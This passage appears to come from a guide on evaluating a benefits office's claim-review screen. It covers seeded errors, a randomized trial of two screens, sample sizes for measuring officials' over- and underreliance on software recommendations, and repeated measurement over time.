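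Airport screeners take far more tests, an average of 345 every six months, but Buser and colleagues still advise caution about judging individuals. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. For consequences such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. Reaching that took 159 tests per person in the first six months and 324 in the last six, when most screeners scored so highly that chance accounted for more of the differences. A benefits office will rarely run that many tests, so it should use seeded errors to evaluate its review screen rather than its staff.

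### A trial of two screens

An office can test whether a new screen works by randomly assigning some of its officials to it and leaving the others on the old one. Claims would be distributed between the two groups at random, and both groups would get the same seeded errors. Assigning screens by official is safer than assigning them by claim, because an official who used both screens might carry habits from one to the other.

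For each screen, the office should record overreliance, underreliance, time per claim, and officials' workload ratings from a short questionnaire. Logs of opened documents can help explain a result but shouldn't count as a success by themselves.

Underreliance is the hardest of these to measure precisely. Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting the changes in the earlier example, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

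| Change to detect | Cases needed per screen |
|---|---|
| Overreliance falls from 60% to 40% | About 95 wrong recommendations |
| Underreliance rises from 5% to 8% | About 1,050 right recommendations |

A trial only large enough to detect a change in overreliance could easily find the improvement and miss the rise in underreliance that cancels it out. Yan's classroom experiment had this problem. These numbers also hold only if every decision is independent. If each official decides ten seeded claims and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between officials, the office needs about 180 wrong recommendations per screen instead of 95.

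However, experts can find the right recommendations that officials wrongly rejected by checking only the overrides. To get 1,050 right recommendations per screen, the two groups would decide about 2,330 claims and override about 250. At ten minutes each, checking the overrides would take about 42 hours, compared with nearly 390 for every claim. The experts should decide these claims without seeing the machine's recommendation, which could anchor them too. The office should mix in some accepted claims so that the experts can't assume every file was an override. The accepted claims would also provide an estimate of how many real errors officials miss, which would help check whether the seeded errors are realistic.

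The office should then put both rates into the formula for total errors, using the software's accuracy on real claims, excluding the planted errors. It should decide before the trial how much more a wrongful refusal matters than a wrongful payment. Otherwise, a manager who likes the new screen can choose whichever weighting favours it.

The office should measure more than once, because officials may get used to the new screen, as the students did with security warnings. It could measure in the first week, after a month and after three months, with new seeded claims each time. It should keep some officials on the old screen throughout for comparison, since a software update or a growing backlog could change both groups' results. If the new screen's advantage has disappeared by the last measurement, the office can remove the extra step to save officials' time.
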